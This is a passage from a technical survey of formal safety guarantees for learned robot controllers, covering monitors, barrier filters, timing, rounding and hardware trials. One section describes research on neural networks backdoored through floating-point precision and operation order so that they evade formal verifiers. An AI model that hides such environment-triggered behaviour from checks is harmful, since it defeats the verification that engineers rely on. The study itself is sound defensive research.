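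One solution is to assume only physical limits. Krasowski describes a model that treats each car as a point and deliberately overestimates how sharply it can move, so a real car is unlikely to do anything the model doesn't allow. But the positions the model allows soon cover most of the road, and Krasowski warns that a vehicle at a busy junction might have no certified action except standing still.

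The mobile robot from the section on requirements, driving at 2 m/s, needed about 3.2 m to stop for someone walking towards it. If the designer allows for a child running at 4 m/s, the distance rises to about 5.8 m. A robot in a crowded corridor would rarely have that much space, so it would have to move much more slowly.

Traffic rules let a designer make narrower assumptions about how others will behave, but the designer must then decide what happens when someone breaks the rules. Krasowski and Althoff developed a controller for ships on the open sea that searches for manoeuvres complying with the collision-avoidance rules. If another ship ignores those rules, an emergency controller takes over. The controlled ship is guaranteed always to follow the rules, including a new one for emergencies, but as with legal safety, a collision is still possible.

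Conformance tests are less convincing for models of people than for models of brakes. An engineer can test a wet brake, but cannot ask pedestrians to behave in every dangerous way they might. People also change their behaviour as they get used to a machine. If visitors learn that a robot always stops for them, some may step in front of it on purpose, and recordings made before the robot was introduced would not show this. The operator therefore has to keep comparing the speeds and distances assumed in the model with what people do.

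### Checking the model while the machine runs

A *run-time model monitor* automatically checks after each step whether the result agrees with the model. For the cart, it would compare the new speed with $v+0.1a$ and the new distance with the corresponding prediction. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* combines this monitor with a filter that allows only actions proved safe. The ModelPlex tool derives the monitor's test from the verified model and proves the test correct.

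As long as the monitor finds no disagreement with the model, every state so far has been safe, but the next step may still disagree. In the crash above, the first step matches the model because the brakes can deliver 1.9 m/s². The disagreement appears in the second step, when the speed falls to 1.51 m/s instead of 1.41. By then the cart is 0.24 m from the obstacle and needs 0.38 m to stop.

Testing the brakes earlier would help more. At the start of each shift, the cart could brake hard for 0.3 s in an open area. Its speed would fall by 0.9 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s, a difference large enough to detect even with some sensor error. The operator could then lower the speed limit before the cart came near anyone.

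Once a monitor fires, the proof no longer applies, and the system needs a planned response. Fulton and Platzer let their learner choose any action at that point, including those the proof would have ruled out, because an inaccurate model may rule out the wrong actions. They tested this with a simulated car that had to follow another at a safe distance. To make the model inaccurate, they shifted the cars' relative position by two units in 5% of steps.

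After 1,000 training steps, the controller crashed in 3 of about 12,800 starting situations, compared with 10,950 for one trained by ordinary learning. It avoided crashes mostly by driving too cautiously, losing track of the car in front in 12,539 cases and keeping a steady distance in only 306. Another version rewarded the learner for returning to situations that the model describes. When errors occurred in half of all steps, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

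Letting the agent choose freely is easier to defend in a simulator than on a real machine. For the cart, full braking is the best response even if the brakes are weaker than expected, because it still reduces the impact. A drone in flight has no equivalent of standing still on the ground, so its designer might widen the disturbance bound, slow the drone down and send it to a landing site. The designer would need to test that plan separately, because the same fault may affect it.

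*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) proposes starting with several models instead of one. The learner takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and discards models that its observations contradict. Suppose three models of the cart give its braking deceleration as 2.5, 3 and 4 m/s². At first the learner must allow for the weakest braking, which takes 0.8 m to stop the cart from 2 m/s. Once a test stop shows that the brakes deliver 3 m/s², the learner discards the other two models and the distance falls to 0.67 m.

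The method also works for uncertain behaviour. In one simulation, a pedestrian might stay on the pavement or step onto a crossing, and the car had to be safe in both cases. Fulton and Platzer also repeated the car-following task with an unknown error in the car's acceleration. The new method had no collisions, while their earlier one had 204 in 1,000 training episodes.

The proof requires one of the starting models to be accurate and stay accurate. If the cart's brakes deliver 2 m/s², the observations will contradict all three models. The published algorithm would then allow all actions, because no models would remain to restrict them. A designer should program a safe response for that case. The basic algorithm also never restores a discarded model, so if it discards the weak-brake model on dry concrete, it will not account for weak braking when the cart reaches a wet patch.

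### Policies trained on a simplified model

Designers often simplify a model to make training faster. A drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, but a simplified simulator can apply any tilt the policy commands immediately. On the real drone, a separate controller turns the policy's commands into motor forces, and the actual tilt lags behind the command.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety this lag can cost. "Zero-shot" means that the policy runs on the full system without further training. If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least $1-\delta$, then on the full system

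$$\Pr(\text{safe for } T \text{ steps})\ \ge\ 1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D)$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial difference between the commanded and actual tilt, and $\alpha$ is the share of that difference that remains after each step. $D$ is an upper limit on the total change in the commands over the whole run, $\beta$ is how much each change adds to the error, and $L$ is how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's next position and speed.

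The proof first shows that a tilt error of size $e$ changes the probabilities for the next step by at most $Le$. It then adds up these changes. An initial error shrinks by the factor $\alpha$ at every step, so its total effect is at most

$$L(e_0+\alpha e_0+\alpha^2e_0+\dots)=\frac{L\,e_0}{1-\alpha}$$

and each later change in the commands contributes in the same way.

With $\delta=0.025$, $L=0.01$, $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and no initial error, the bound is $0.975-0.01D$. If the commands change by a total of $D=2$ units, the drone stays safe with probability at least 95.5%. But $D$ grows as the drone manoeuvres. At one unit per second, the bound reaches zero after about 98 seconds and then guarantees nothing. A controller that tracks commands more closely, or a policy that changes them more gently, would keep the bound useful for longer.

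The theorem covers only the lag. It assumes the simplified model would correctly predict the drone's position and speed given the actual tilt, so a wrong mass or unmodelled wind could still invalidate the result. It also assumes the drone's position does not affect how it tilts, which may not hold close to a wall or the ground.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor that had to reach a target at the edge of its permitted area. They tried tilt controllers with different settings, each from 100 starting points. Only slow, poorly damped controllers ever failed to keep the drone safe.

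This result supports the general tendency but not the exact bound. The theorem applies only if the motion includes some randomness. Without it, even a tiny difference in tilt leads with certainty to a different next state, and no finite $L$ exists. The equations for the simulated quadrotor include no randomness. Training also limited the average share of unsafe steps, a much weaker requirement than the theorem's limit on their expected number.

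### Whether proofs about models carry weight

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue for building AI systems around proofs of this kind. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Others can then check the proof without trusting the system or its developers.

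Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the real world does not come with a complete set of rules from which to prove things, and that even with such rules, a system could rarely obtain accurate enough models and data about its starting conditions. On this view, the hard part is making the model accurate. The cart example partly supports this view. Its safety proof takes a few lines of algebra, but establishing how its brakes behave on every floor, with every load and at every stage of wear could take months.

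The tilting robot mount is even better evidence for the objection. Engineers can test an assumption they have written down, but few would think to write "the mounting does not tilt". Tang and Althoff discovered the tilt because they tested a speed at which it occurred.

A proof still greatly reduces what engineers have to test. Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that modern autonomous systems are too complex for testing alone, and that verification can rule out large classes of faulty behaviour during design. Without a proof, a tester would have to try the cart's policy at many combinations of speed and distance, and repeat the tests after every round of training. A proof lets the tester concentrate on the brakes and the proof's other assumptions, and the results of those tests remain valid however often the policy changes.

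Both arguments have force, and which one matters more depends on the assumption. "The brakes deliver at least 3 m/s²" is a narrow claim that a tester can verify by measurement and a monitor can check every day. "Nobody runs towards the robot" is also narrow, but it will sometimes be false, and no test before deployment can show how often. A proof that depends on the second claim may be just as rigorous, but it provides much less protection. For each assumption, a reviewer should ask who measured it, under what conditions, and what the machine does if it is wrong.

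## Checking sensing, timing and software

The cart can crash despite a correct proof, even if its brakes again deliver the full 4 m/s² that the model assumes. Its filter uses a sensor reading that may differ from the true distance, and the filter's command takes time to reach the brakes.

From 2 m/s, full braking stops the cart in 0.50 m. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 0.05 m, and 0.05 s pass between the reading and the moment the brakes act, the stopping-distance condition given earlier requires

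$$0.50+0.05+2\times 0.05=0.65\ \text{m}$$

At a reading of 0.6 m, the filter calculates that the cart has 0.1 m to spare. In the worst case, the obstacle is actually 0.55 m away and the cart travels 0.1 m before it starts to slow down, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s. Approaching at 1.9 m/s would have prevented the collision. Errors of this kind are often easy to allow for once somebody has measured them.

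### Errors in the estimated state

Hard guarantees require measurements with known error bounds, but a real robot must estimate much of its state. A legged robot can estimate its position by adding up its steps, a method called odometry, but small errors accumulate as it walks. A camera-based system tracks visual features from frame to frame and combines them with measurements of acceleration and rotation. It also reports how uncertain its estimate is, and that uncertainty changes as the robot moves.

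The reported uncertainty is usually a statistical figure based on an assumed noise model. An engineer can turn it into a bound by choosing a cutoff, such as three standard deviations, but a proof that uses this bound gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Given a bound, designers can make a filter robust in two ways, which Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, call point-based and set-based. A point-based filter applies the barrier condition to the estimate $\hat s$ and demands an extra margin $\rho$:

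$$\nabla h(\hat s)\cdot\big(f(\hat s)+g(\hat s)\,a\big)-\rho\ \ge\ -\kappa\,h(\hat s)$$

A set-based filter looks for one action $a$ that satisfies the ordinary condition in every state within the error bound.

For the cart, both methods can amount to subtracting 0.05 m from the reading. They differ more for a robot walking straight at a pillar. If the robot is actually slightly left of the centre line, it should pass on the left, and if it is slightly right, on the right. A set-based filter needs an action that works in both cases, so it may have to slow the robot down. A point-based filter steers to one side, but it can let the robot hit the pillar if $\rho$ is too small for the actual error.

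Rober and colleagues compared such filters in 1,000 simulated flights of a quadrotor with 12 state variables. At the larger of two reported error levels, 17.7% of flights were unsafe with an ordinary barrier filter, and between 3.8% and 15.7% were unsafe with three existing point-based filters. No flights were unsafe with a set-based filter, though 2% ran out of time. The set-based filter took 45 milliseconds per decision, compared with about half a millisecond for the ordinary filter.

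The team's own filter assumes the worst case for how the safety margin changes on its own, but uses the estimated state to predict the effect of a motor command. That leaves one gap, because the same command may have a different effect in the true state. After choosing an action, the filter can calculate the largest possible difference and certify the action if the spare margin covers it. This version had no unsafe flights and took 2.3 milliseconds. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network. It was just as safe in the tests and took 0.6 milliseconds, but has no formal guarantee.

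The learned version also ran on a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot's odometry underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. The ordinary filter avoided collisions in seven of ten runs and the learned one in all ten. If the two filters were equally good, chance would produce a split like this about one time in ten. The team had set the error bound to cover both errors, so the runs tested the filter only with a correct bound.

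A suitable bound on estimation error may have to change from moment to moment. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), a robot with a camera and motion sensors had to stay behind a taped boundary beyond which it could fall. The robot violated this limit when its safety filter made no allowance for estimation error, and also when the filter adjusted its allowance to the distance from the boundary but ignored the current uncertainty. With a fixed allowance, the robot braked early and followed its path less closely.

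No value of $\rho$ covers an obstacle that the camera misses altogether. Designers usually add a second sensor that works on a different principle, such as a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive bumper. They then have to argue that glare, dust or a glass door will not make both sensors fail at once.

### Gaps, delays and missed deadlines

A barrier filter that acts at intervals needs an extra margin, because the machine can leave the safe set between readings. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, calculate this margin. If $\dot h$ is the rate at which the safety margin $h$ changes at the reading, and $M$ limits how fast that rate can itself change, then after a time $\tau$

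$$h(\tau)\ \ge\ h+\tau\,\dot h-\tfrac12 M\tau^2$$

Setting $\tau$ to the full interval $\Delta t$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at least zero gives the least cautious form of their condition:

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\frac{h}{\Delta t}+\tfrac12 M\,\Delta t$$

The lower bound on $h(\tau)$ is concave, so if it is nonnegative at both ends of the interval, it is nonnegative throughout. For the cart, $M$ is 3 m/s² and the last term is 0.15 m/s. With 0.1 m to spare, this bound requires the cart to brake at 2.3 m/s² or more, whereas the exact minimum is 1.9 m/s². Halving the interval halves the last term.

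Delay is a separate problem because the previous command stays in effect while the computer calculates the new one. If the previous command was to accelerate at 1 m/s², the cart speeds up during the 0.05 s delay, and the distance it needs grows from 0.65 m to about 0.68 m.

*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) derives the margin that covers such a delay for machines with linear dynamics and bounded disturbances. Suppose a calculation takes $T$ seconds and a fixed command can lose at most $\alpha$ units of margin per second. The program must start calculating while the current command still has a margin of $\alpha T$. The new command needs a margin of more than $2\alpha T$ at the time of the reading, because it can lose $\alpha T$ before it takes effect and must still have $\alpha T$ left to cover the next calculation.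 If no command has that much margin in some safe state, the computer is too slow for the machine and the theorem does not apply.

A controller can also predict the machine's state when the command takes effect, and check the command against that state. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) shows that with an accurate prediction, the ordinary barrier condition is enough to guarantee safety. The guarantee starts only after the first delay has passed, because no command from the controller can affect the machine before then. The designer has to ensure by other means that the machine is safe during that initial delay.

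Using a poor prediction to correct for delayed data can be worse than making no correction. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026) simulated swarms whose members took turns to broadcast their positions. No swarm had a collision when the data were current. When a full round of broadcasts took 250 milliseconds, half of a 50-member swarm collided. A learned predictor prevented all of those collisions. A simpler predictor did worse than no prediction because it estimated speed from the last two noisy positions, and a small position error divided by a short time gives a large speed error. When a round took 125 milliseconds, the learned predictor caused a few collisions, while the uncorrected swarm had none.

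Some published guarantees leave timing out. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) say that their guarantee holds for the model at the moments when the controller runs, and that it assumes reliable communication without delay. Anyone using such a safety filter on real cars would have to add margins for the time between those moments and for communication delays and failures. A designer can also shorten the delay by running the filter on the machine. *Where to Put Safety?* (2026) tested a simulated robot arm controlled over a network, and the number of unsafe runs rose from 4 in the scenario with the least delay to 18 in the one with the most.

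A calculation may also finish late or not at all. The robust filter on the camera-guided robot took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available in each control step, but that is weak evidence of how long the slowest step in a month of operation would take. *REPOSE* (2026) notes that many control systems can tolerate occasional late results. Engineers describe this tolerance with a *weakly-hard* limit, which *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) defines as at most $m$ missed deadlines in any $K$ consecutive runs.

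For a safety filter, the number of deadlines missed in a row matters more than the share missed. Each miss keeps the old command in force for another 0.1 s, and the cart travels 0.2 m in that time. A limit of two misses in 100 still allows both to occur together, in which case the cart travels 0.4 m unchecked. The stopping manoeuvre that Thumm and colleagues keep in reserve solves this, provided that something, such as a separate timer called a watchdog, starts it when the filter is late. The watchdog should run on its own hardware, because a fault that stalls the filter could otherwise stall the watchdog too.

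### Rounding and solver failure

Projection filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step, and general-purpose solvers stop when a numerical test suggests that the answer is close enough. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) point out in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that designers using these solvers cannot know in advance how much calculation a step will need. They also note that a solver can fail because of numerical trouble or because no safe command exists, and the failure does not show which.

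Their alternative works for filters with one safety condition and a fixed range for each motor or brake. Suppose a vehicle needs 4 units of braking, and the policy requests 1 unit from each of two equally effective brakes. The filter splits the missing 2 units equally, raising each brake to 2 units. If the rear brake can deliver only 1.5, the filter holds it at 1.5 and raises the front brake to 2.5. With $n$ brakes, this takes at most $n$ rounds if the policy's request was within the limits. If all the brakes together cannot deliver 4 units, adding up their limits at the start reveals this.

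The number of rounds is then known, but finding how long they take on a particular processor requires analyzing the compiled program. Rounding errors can also make a program compute that a command just meets the safety condition when the exact value falls slightly short. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore check each command separately with interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The check can show that the command is safe, show that no safe command exists, or be inconclusive. A cautious designer would treat an inconclusive result as a refusal and use the backup controller.

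Xu and colleagues also separate finding a command from approving it. Their solver works on a simplified problem, and an exact check of the original safety condition then certifies its output. This is generally useful because a simple check can catch a complicated solver's mistakes. For the cart, an extra millimetre of distance would be many times larger than needed to cover the rounding in the acceptance formula. A solver that stops too early is more dangerous because its error has no obvious limit.

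### Neural networks that change when deployed

A neural network adds up thousands of products, and rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. In single precision (32-bit), $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{24}+1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. In double precision (64-bit), it gives 1. Changing the order to $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1 in both. Graphics processors split the network's sums into parts, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

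Programs that verify neural networks prove statements about the network as a mathematical function computed with exact numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit the difference between this function and the network as it runs on a computer. They hid a few extra neurons in a network that recognises handwritten digits. These neurons compute sums like the one above and change the network's answers when the result shows that the network is running in a particular environment.

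One of the networks was 98% accurate in 64-bit precision but 0.1% accurate in 32-bit precision. Another was 0.1% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98% accurate when it processed ten, using the same graphics processor and library in both cases. All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of arithmetic operations.

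The networks in this experiment were sabotaged. The outputs of a network that has not been tampered with normally differ only slightly between computers, which matters mainly for inputs where the proof had almost no margin. But the experiment shows that a certificate for the mathematical function does not limit what the installed program does, so someone who buys a policy from a supplier cannot rule out sabotage by examining the certificate.

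Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier will have to assume a fixed environment and calculate its bounds with the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed program. An engineer would then have to freeze the processor type, library version and batch size along with the policy, and repeat the verification after changing any of them. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, but they do not offer a finished remedy.

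Verifying the program code directly would avoid the problem, but the tools are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right in 11% of cases, wrong in 3%, and reached no verdict in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

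One of the test cases is a function that should never decrease as its input rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input slightly above 15. Even this small decrease means that a proof relying on the function never decreasing does not hold for the program. Manino and colleagues note that errors in converting numbers between formats have destroyed a $370 million rocket in flight and contributed to deaths through a faulty air-defence missile.

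### Bugs at the edges of verified software

The best evidence on what goes wrong in verified software comes from outside robotics. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The team found 16 bugs:

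- Eleven were in the layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in the specifications.

The study found no bugs in the verified protocols, although unverified systems of the same kind have many there, so the proofs apparently worked where they applied. It did find bugs in the interface code, typically a few hundred lines long, where the developers had made wrong assumptions about the outside world. One server crashed when a message arrived in pieces, because its developers had assumed that a single call to the operating system would return the whole message. Another accepted duplicate packets, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. The study also found bugs in the verification tools, one of which could make the verification framework accept incorrect programs.

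If a cart's controller accepts a delayed duplicate of an old range reading, the filter will overestimate the distance to the obstacle. A sensor driver may also repeat its last value when the sensor fails, or report millimetres when the filter uses metres. The proof does not cover these faults because it starts from the number the driver delivers.

Fonseca and colleagues wrote testing tools that focus on the interfaces rather than the verified code, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A team building a safety filter could test its interfaces in the same way by dropping, repeating, delaying and truncating messages between the sensor, filter and brakes, and checking each time that the machine stops safely. It should also check that the verifier rejects a filter with a known mistake.

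Three research prototypes are a small sample, and results from data servers may not carry over to robots. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reaches a similar conclusion about hand-written implementations of a formally specified protocol. It argues that the code is only as sound as the programmers' assumptions, but that there would be far more bugs without the specification. Antithesis sells testing software, so it has an interest in the result.

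### Verifying a filter or a policy

An engineer could try to prove the policy itself safe instead of using a filter. A verifier would search all inputs that describe a dangerous situation for one that makes the network choose a forbidden action. This problem is NP-complete, and in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Verifying a trained policy is likely to reveal inputs for which it behaves unsafely. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies on each of two simulated navigation tasks. On one task, the five best reached their target in about 95% of trials and had no collisions in 100 random trials. The verifier found inputs for which each of the five would behave unsafely, and the team found no policy that was safe for every input. In later runs without a filter,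 the five policies had collision rates of 0.2% to 0.6%.

When a policy fails verification, the engineer learns that it is unsafe but gets no safe action to use instead. Retraining produces a new network that has to be verified again, whereas a filter's proof holds for any policy. The cart's filter is one inequality and a braking command, so a person can read it in a minute and test it at its limits.

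Running a filter at every step takes a lot of computation. In Corsi and colleagues' tests, decisions took 31 to 40 times as much computation when every action was checked, although the filter changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. They reduce the computation by verifying in advance the regions of the input space where the policy is always safe, and running the filter only outside them. The guarantee then also depends on the verifier, and on the installed network behaving like the verified one. If the machine has computing time to spare, running the filter at every step is easier to defend.

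### Checklist

A reviewer can ask for the evidence in the second column before the machine runs. The operator can program alarms for most of the signs in the third column.

| Assumption | Evidence | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed errors stay within their bounds | Comparison with an independent reference, such as motion capture, in all permitted conditions | Two sensors differ by more than their bounds allow |
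| The sensors detect every relevant obstacle | Trials with dark, low, thin and transparent objects | A second sensor or the bumper finds something the first one missed |
| The machine stays safe between readings | A margin calculated from the interval and the machine's fastest possible changes | A faster recording shows a violation between two readings |
| Commands take effect within the assumed delay | Measurements from sensor reading to braking force, with the computer fully loaded | A reading is older than the limit when the filter uses it |
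| The filter never misses more deadlines in a row than the margin covers | Worst-case analysis of the compiled program, and a test of the watchdog | The watchdog starts the backup controller |
| The solver's command meets the safety condition | A separate check that allows for rounding | The check rejects the command or cannot decide |
| The installed network matches the verified one | A proof for the same precision, order of operations, library and processor | A recorded input gives a different output on the machine |
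| The interfaces deliver correct and current data | Tests with lost, repeated, late and incomplete messages | Time stamps run backwards, or a position jumps further than the machine can move |
| The verifier rejects faulty programs | Trials with deliberate mistakes | The verifier accepts one of them |
| The specification covers the real hazard | Review by someone who did not write it | A near miss occurs in a run that the log records as safe |

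## Testing the guarantee on real robots

A trial on a physical robot tests all the assumptions in that checklist at once. If the robot breaks a limit, at least one assumption was false, or the proof or the program contains an error. If it stays within its limits, the trial may still have been too gentle to expose such a problem. Many papers report careful counts of violations in simulation and then describe a few successful runs on hardware, so readers have to check whether each number comes from simulation or the physical robot.

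### One filter on an arm and a humanoid

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same barrier-based filter, Acc-CBF-QP, on two physical robots. The filter limits the position, speed and torque of each joint and keeps parts of the robot from hitting each other. At each step it searches for joint accelerations that satisfy all these limits and stay as close as possible to the policy's command. A torque version stays close to the policy's torques, and an acceleration version to the accelerations those torques would produce.

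The simpler robot, a Kinova arm with seven joints, ran a publicly available policy trained without safety limits. In normal use, the arm moved back and forth ten times between two targets 20 cm apart, and the filter made no measurable difference to its path. The team then gave the policy the wrong reference posture, using the manufacturer's default instead of the one from training. Without the filter, a joint passed its limit and the robot shut itself down, but with either version of the filter the arm stayed within all its limits. Only this one kind of fault had provoked violations on the arm.

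The other robot was a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy came from the constraints-as-terminations method and had learned to stay within limits on joint position and torque and to keep its ankles apart. The filter used the same limits and added limits on joint speed and on collisions between other body parts. The team ran the robot for about a minute in each mode. The table gives the violations per second on the physical robot.

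| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the torque version, but almost all of that reduction was in torque violations. Torque is the easiest limit to enforce because the filter sets the torque command itself and does not have to predict anything. Clipping each command at the limit should have the same effect, and would leave about 1.07 violations per second if the robot otherwise walked the same way. Joint speed is the harder test. Joint-speed violations fell by about a quarter with the torque version and rose by about a quarter with the acceleration version, but the robot walked for only a minute in each mode, so both changes could be due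 to chance.

The speed violations remained because the filter has to predict how the joint will accelerate. Its barrier condition for speed is

$$\ddot q \le \lambda\,(v_{\max}-\dot q)$$

where $\dot q$ is the joint's speed, $\ddot q$ its acceleration, $v_{\max}$ the speed limit and $\lambda$ a positive constant. If the real acceleration always matched the calculated one, the joint could never exceed the limit. But the acceleration also depends on the force of the ground on the feet, and the H1 has no sensors for that force. The filter estimates it from the robot's motion, and the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. If the resulting error in acceleration is at most $\delta$, a joint that starts within its limit satisfies only

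$$\dot q \le v_{\max}+\frac{\delta}{\lambda}$$

because at that speed the braking demanded by the filter just cancels the error. With an error of 20 rad/s² and $\lambda=100$ per second, for example, the joint could exceed its limit by 0.2 rad/s.

Muraccioli and colleagues think the lag probably contributed to the violations. The official model of the robot was also off by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight, and the team could correct it only approximately. In simulation, where the estimated force was almost exact, neither version of the filter allowed any violations.

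A designer could lower the programmed speed limit by $\delta/\lambda$, so that the speed stays within the real limit even when it overshoots the programmed one. That requires a measured bound on $\delta$, but the team tuned the filter's settings by trial and error. A larger $\lambda$ also reduces the overshoot, but only up to a point, because the filter acts once every 2.5 milliseconds.

The team ran its harder tests only in simulation, partly because of the risk to the robot. It commanded high walking speeds in 200 runs per controller, with the same starting conditions for each. Without the filter, 84% of runs ended with a joint passing its limit and 16% with a self-collision, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, the robot broke no limits but fell over in every run after about 3 seconds. Falling was not one of the constraints, so the filter protected the joints but would not have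 protected a person standing next to the robot.

In simulation on uneven ground, the filter sometimes found no acceleration that satisfied all the limits. This happened about 5% of the time with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. The guarantee does not cover those cases, in which the program either damped the joints or went back to the policy's clipped commands.

### Robots that run without a filter

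In the Caltech study, Mestres and colleagues try to train a policy that is safe without a filter. Their algorithm first computes an ordinary update with PPO, the standard method in the filter benchmark. If that update passes a test designed to keep the safety constraint satisfied, the algorithm applies it. Otherwise, it applies the closest update that passes. The method works like a projection filter, but it corrects changes to the policy instead of the robot's actions.

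All training took place in simulation, in ten-second episodes. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk without dropping its body below 0.67 m or tilting too far, to squat without going below 0.4 m, and to crawl with its head and body below 0.2 m. A Crazyflie, a very small drone, learned to fly to changing targets while keeping 10 cm away from obstacles, some of which moved towards it.

The team compared violation rates during this simulated training, with five random seeds per method. Ordinary PPO violated the constraints more often than the new algorithm on every task. On the squatting task, the new algorithm was also safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two established methods for average constraints. It earned more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. But PPO with a suitable penalty for unsafe behaviour was about as safe as the new algorithm and earned about as much reward.

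The trained policies then ran on the physical humanoid and drone without further training. In the drone demonstration, the Crazyflie avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The paper does not report the number of physical trials or the violation rate for either robot. The hardware results therefore show that the policies can work outside the simulator, but not how often they break a limit there.

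Mestres and colleagues are unusually open about the gap between their theory and these experiments. They list several conditions that the experiments did not meet:

- The theorem requires more simulated runs per update than the team used.
- It also requires smaller training steps.
- The safety bound depends on systematic errors in the estimates of reward and safety cost, and the team has no tight limits on those errors.
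- In the crawling task, the height limit tightened from 0.3 to 0.2 m during training, which the analysis does not directly cover.

The team used far fewer runs than the theorem requires. The required number grows slightly faster than the number of weights in the network, and the squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights. Even if the tolerated error in the estimated gradient (the direction of improvement) were as large as the biggest value any single entry could take, the formula would require about 6 million independent runs for each update at 99% confidence. The team used 4,096 parallel simulations, each contributing 24 steps.

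Discounting creates another gap. The paper proves that if a policy meets the discounted cost constraint, then over an episode of $T$ steps

$$\Pr(\text{any violation}) \le \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-k}$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With $\gamma=1$, the right-hand side is exactly $\delta$. The humanoid experiments used $\delta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and 500 steps per episode, which makes it about 3. A probability can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here, even if the policy meets the cost constraint perfectly. The team chose $\gamma=0.99$ because it worked better in practice, and says that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety it observed.

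In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a barrier filter during simulated training and remove it before the robot runs. The reward also penalises every action the filter corrects. The team wanted to avoid running a filter on the robot because noisy state estimates make that difficult.

The simulated tests measure how much worse the system performs without the filter. A moving point had to reach a goal in 1,000 random environments without hitting an obstacle or wall.

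| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty from 1.0% to 7.3%. The policy trained with the filter alone did even worse without it than a policy trained without any protection, presumably because it had learned to depend on the corrections. With the filter off, training with both was barely better than training with the penalty alone, but the difference grew to about four percentage points when the team added random disturbances to the motion.

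In hardware tests, a G1 humanoid walked around obstacles even when its speed command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs with 0.3 m high steps, where a policy trained without the barrier tripped. Yang and colleagues report no trial counts for these tests. Their theorem covers a simplified model with the filter's corrections applied, so it does not apply to the robot once the filter is removed.

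### Filters that plan ahead on hardware

A filter that plans several steps ahead has to finish planning before the plan is out of date. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to cross a floor cluttered with objects. The filter simulates the next five footsteps in full detail and, if it predicts a collision, searches for safer places to put the feet. It replans three times a second, while the walking policy runs 50 times a second.

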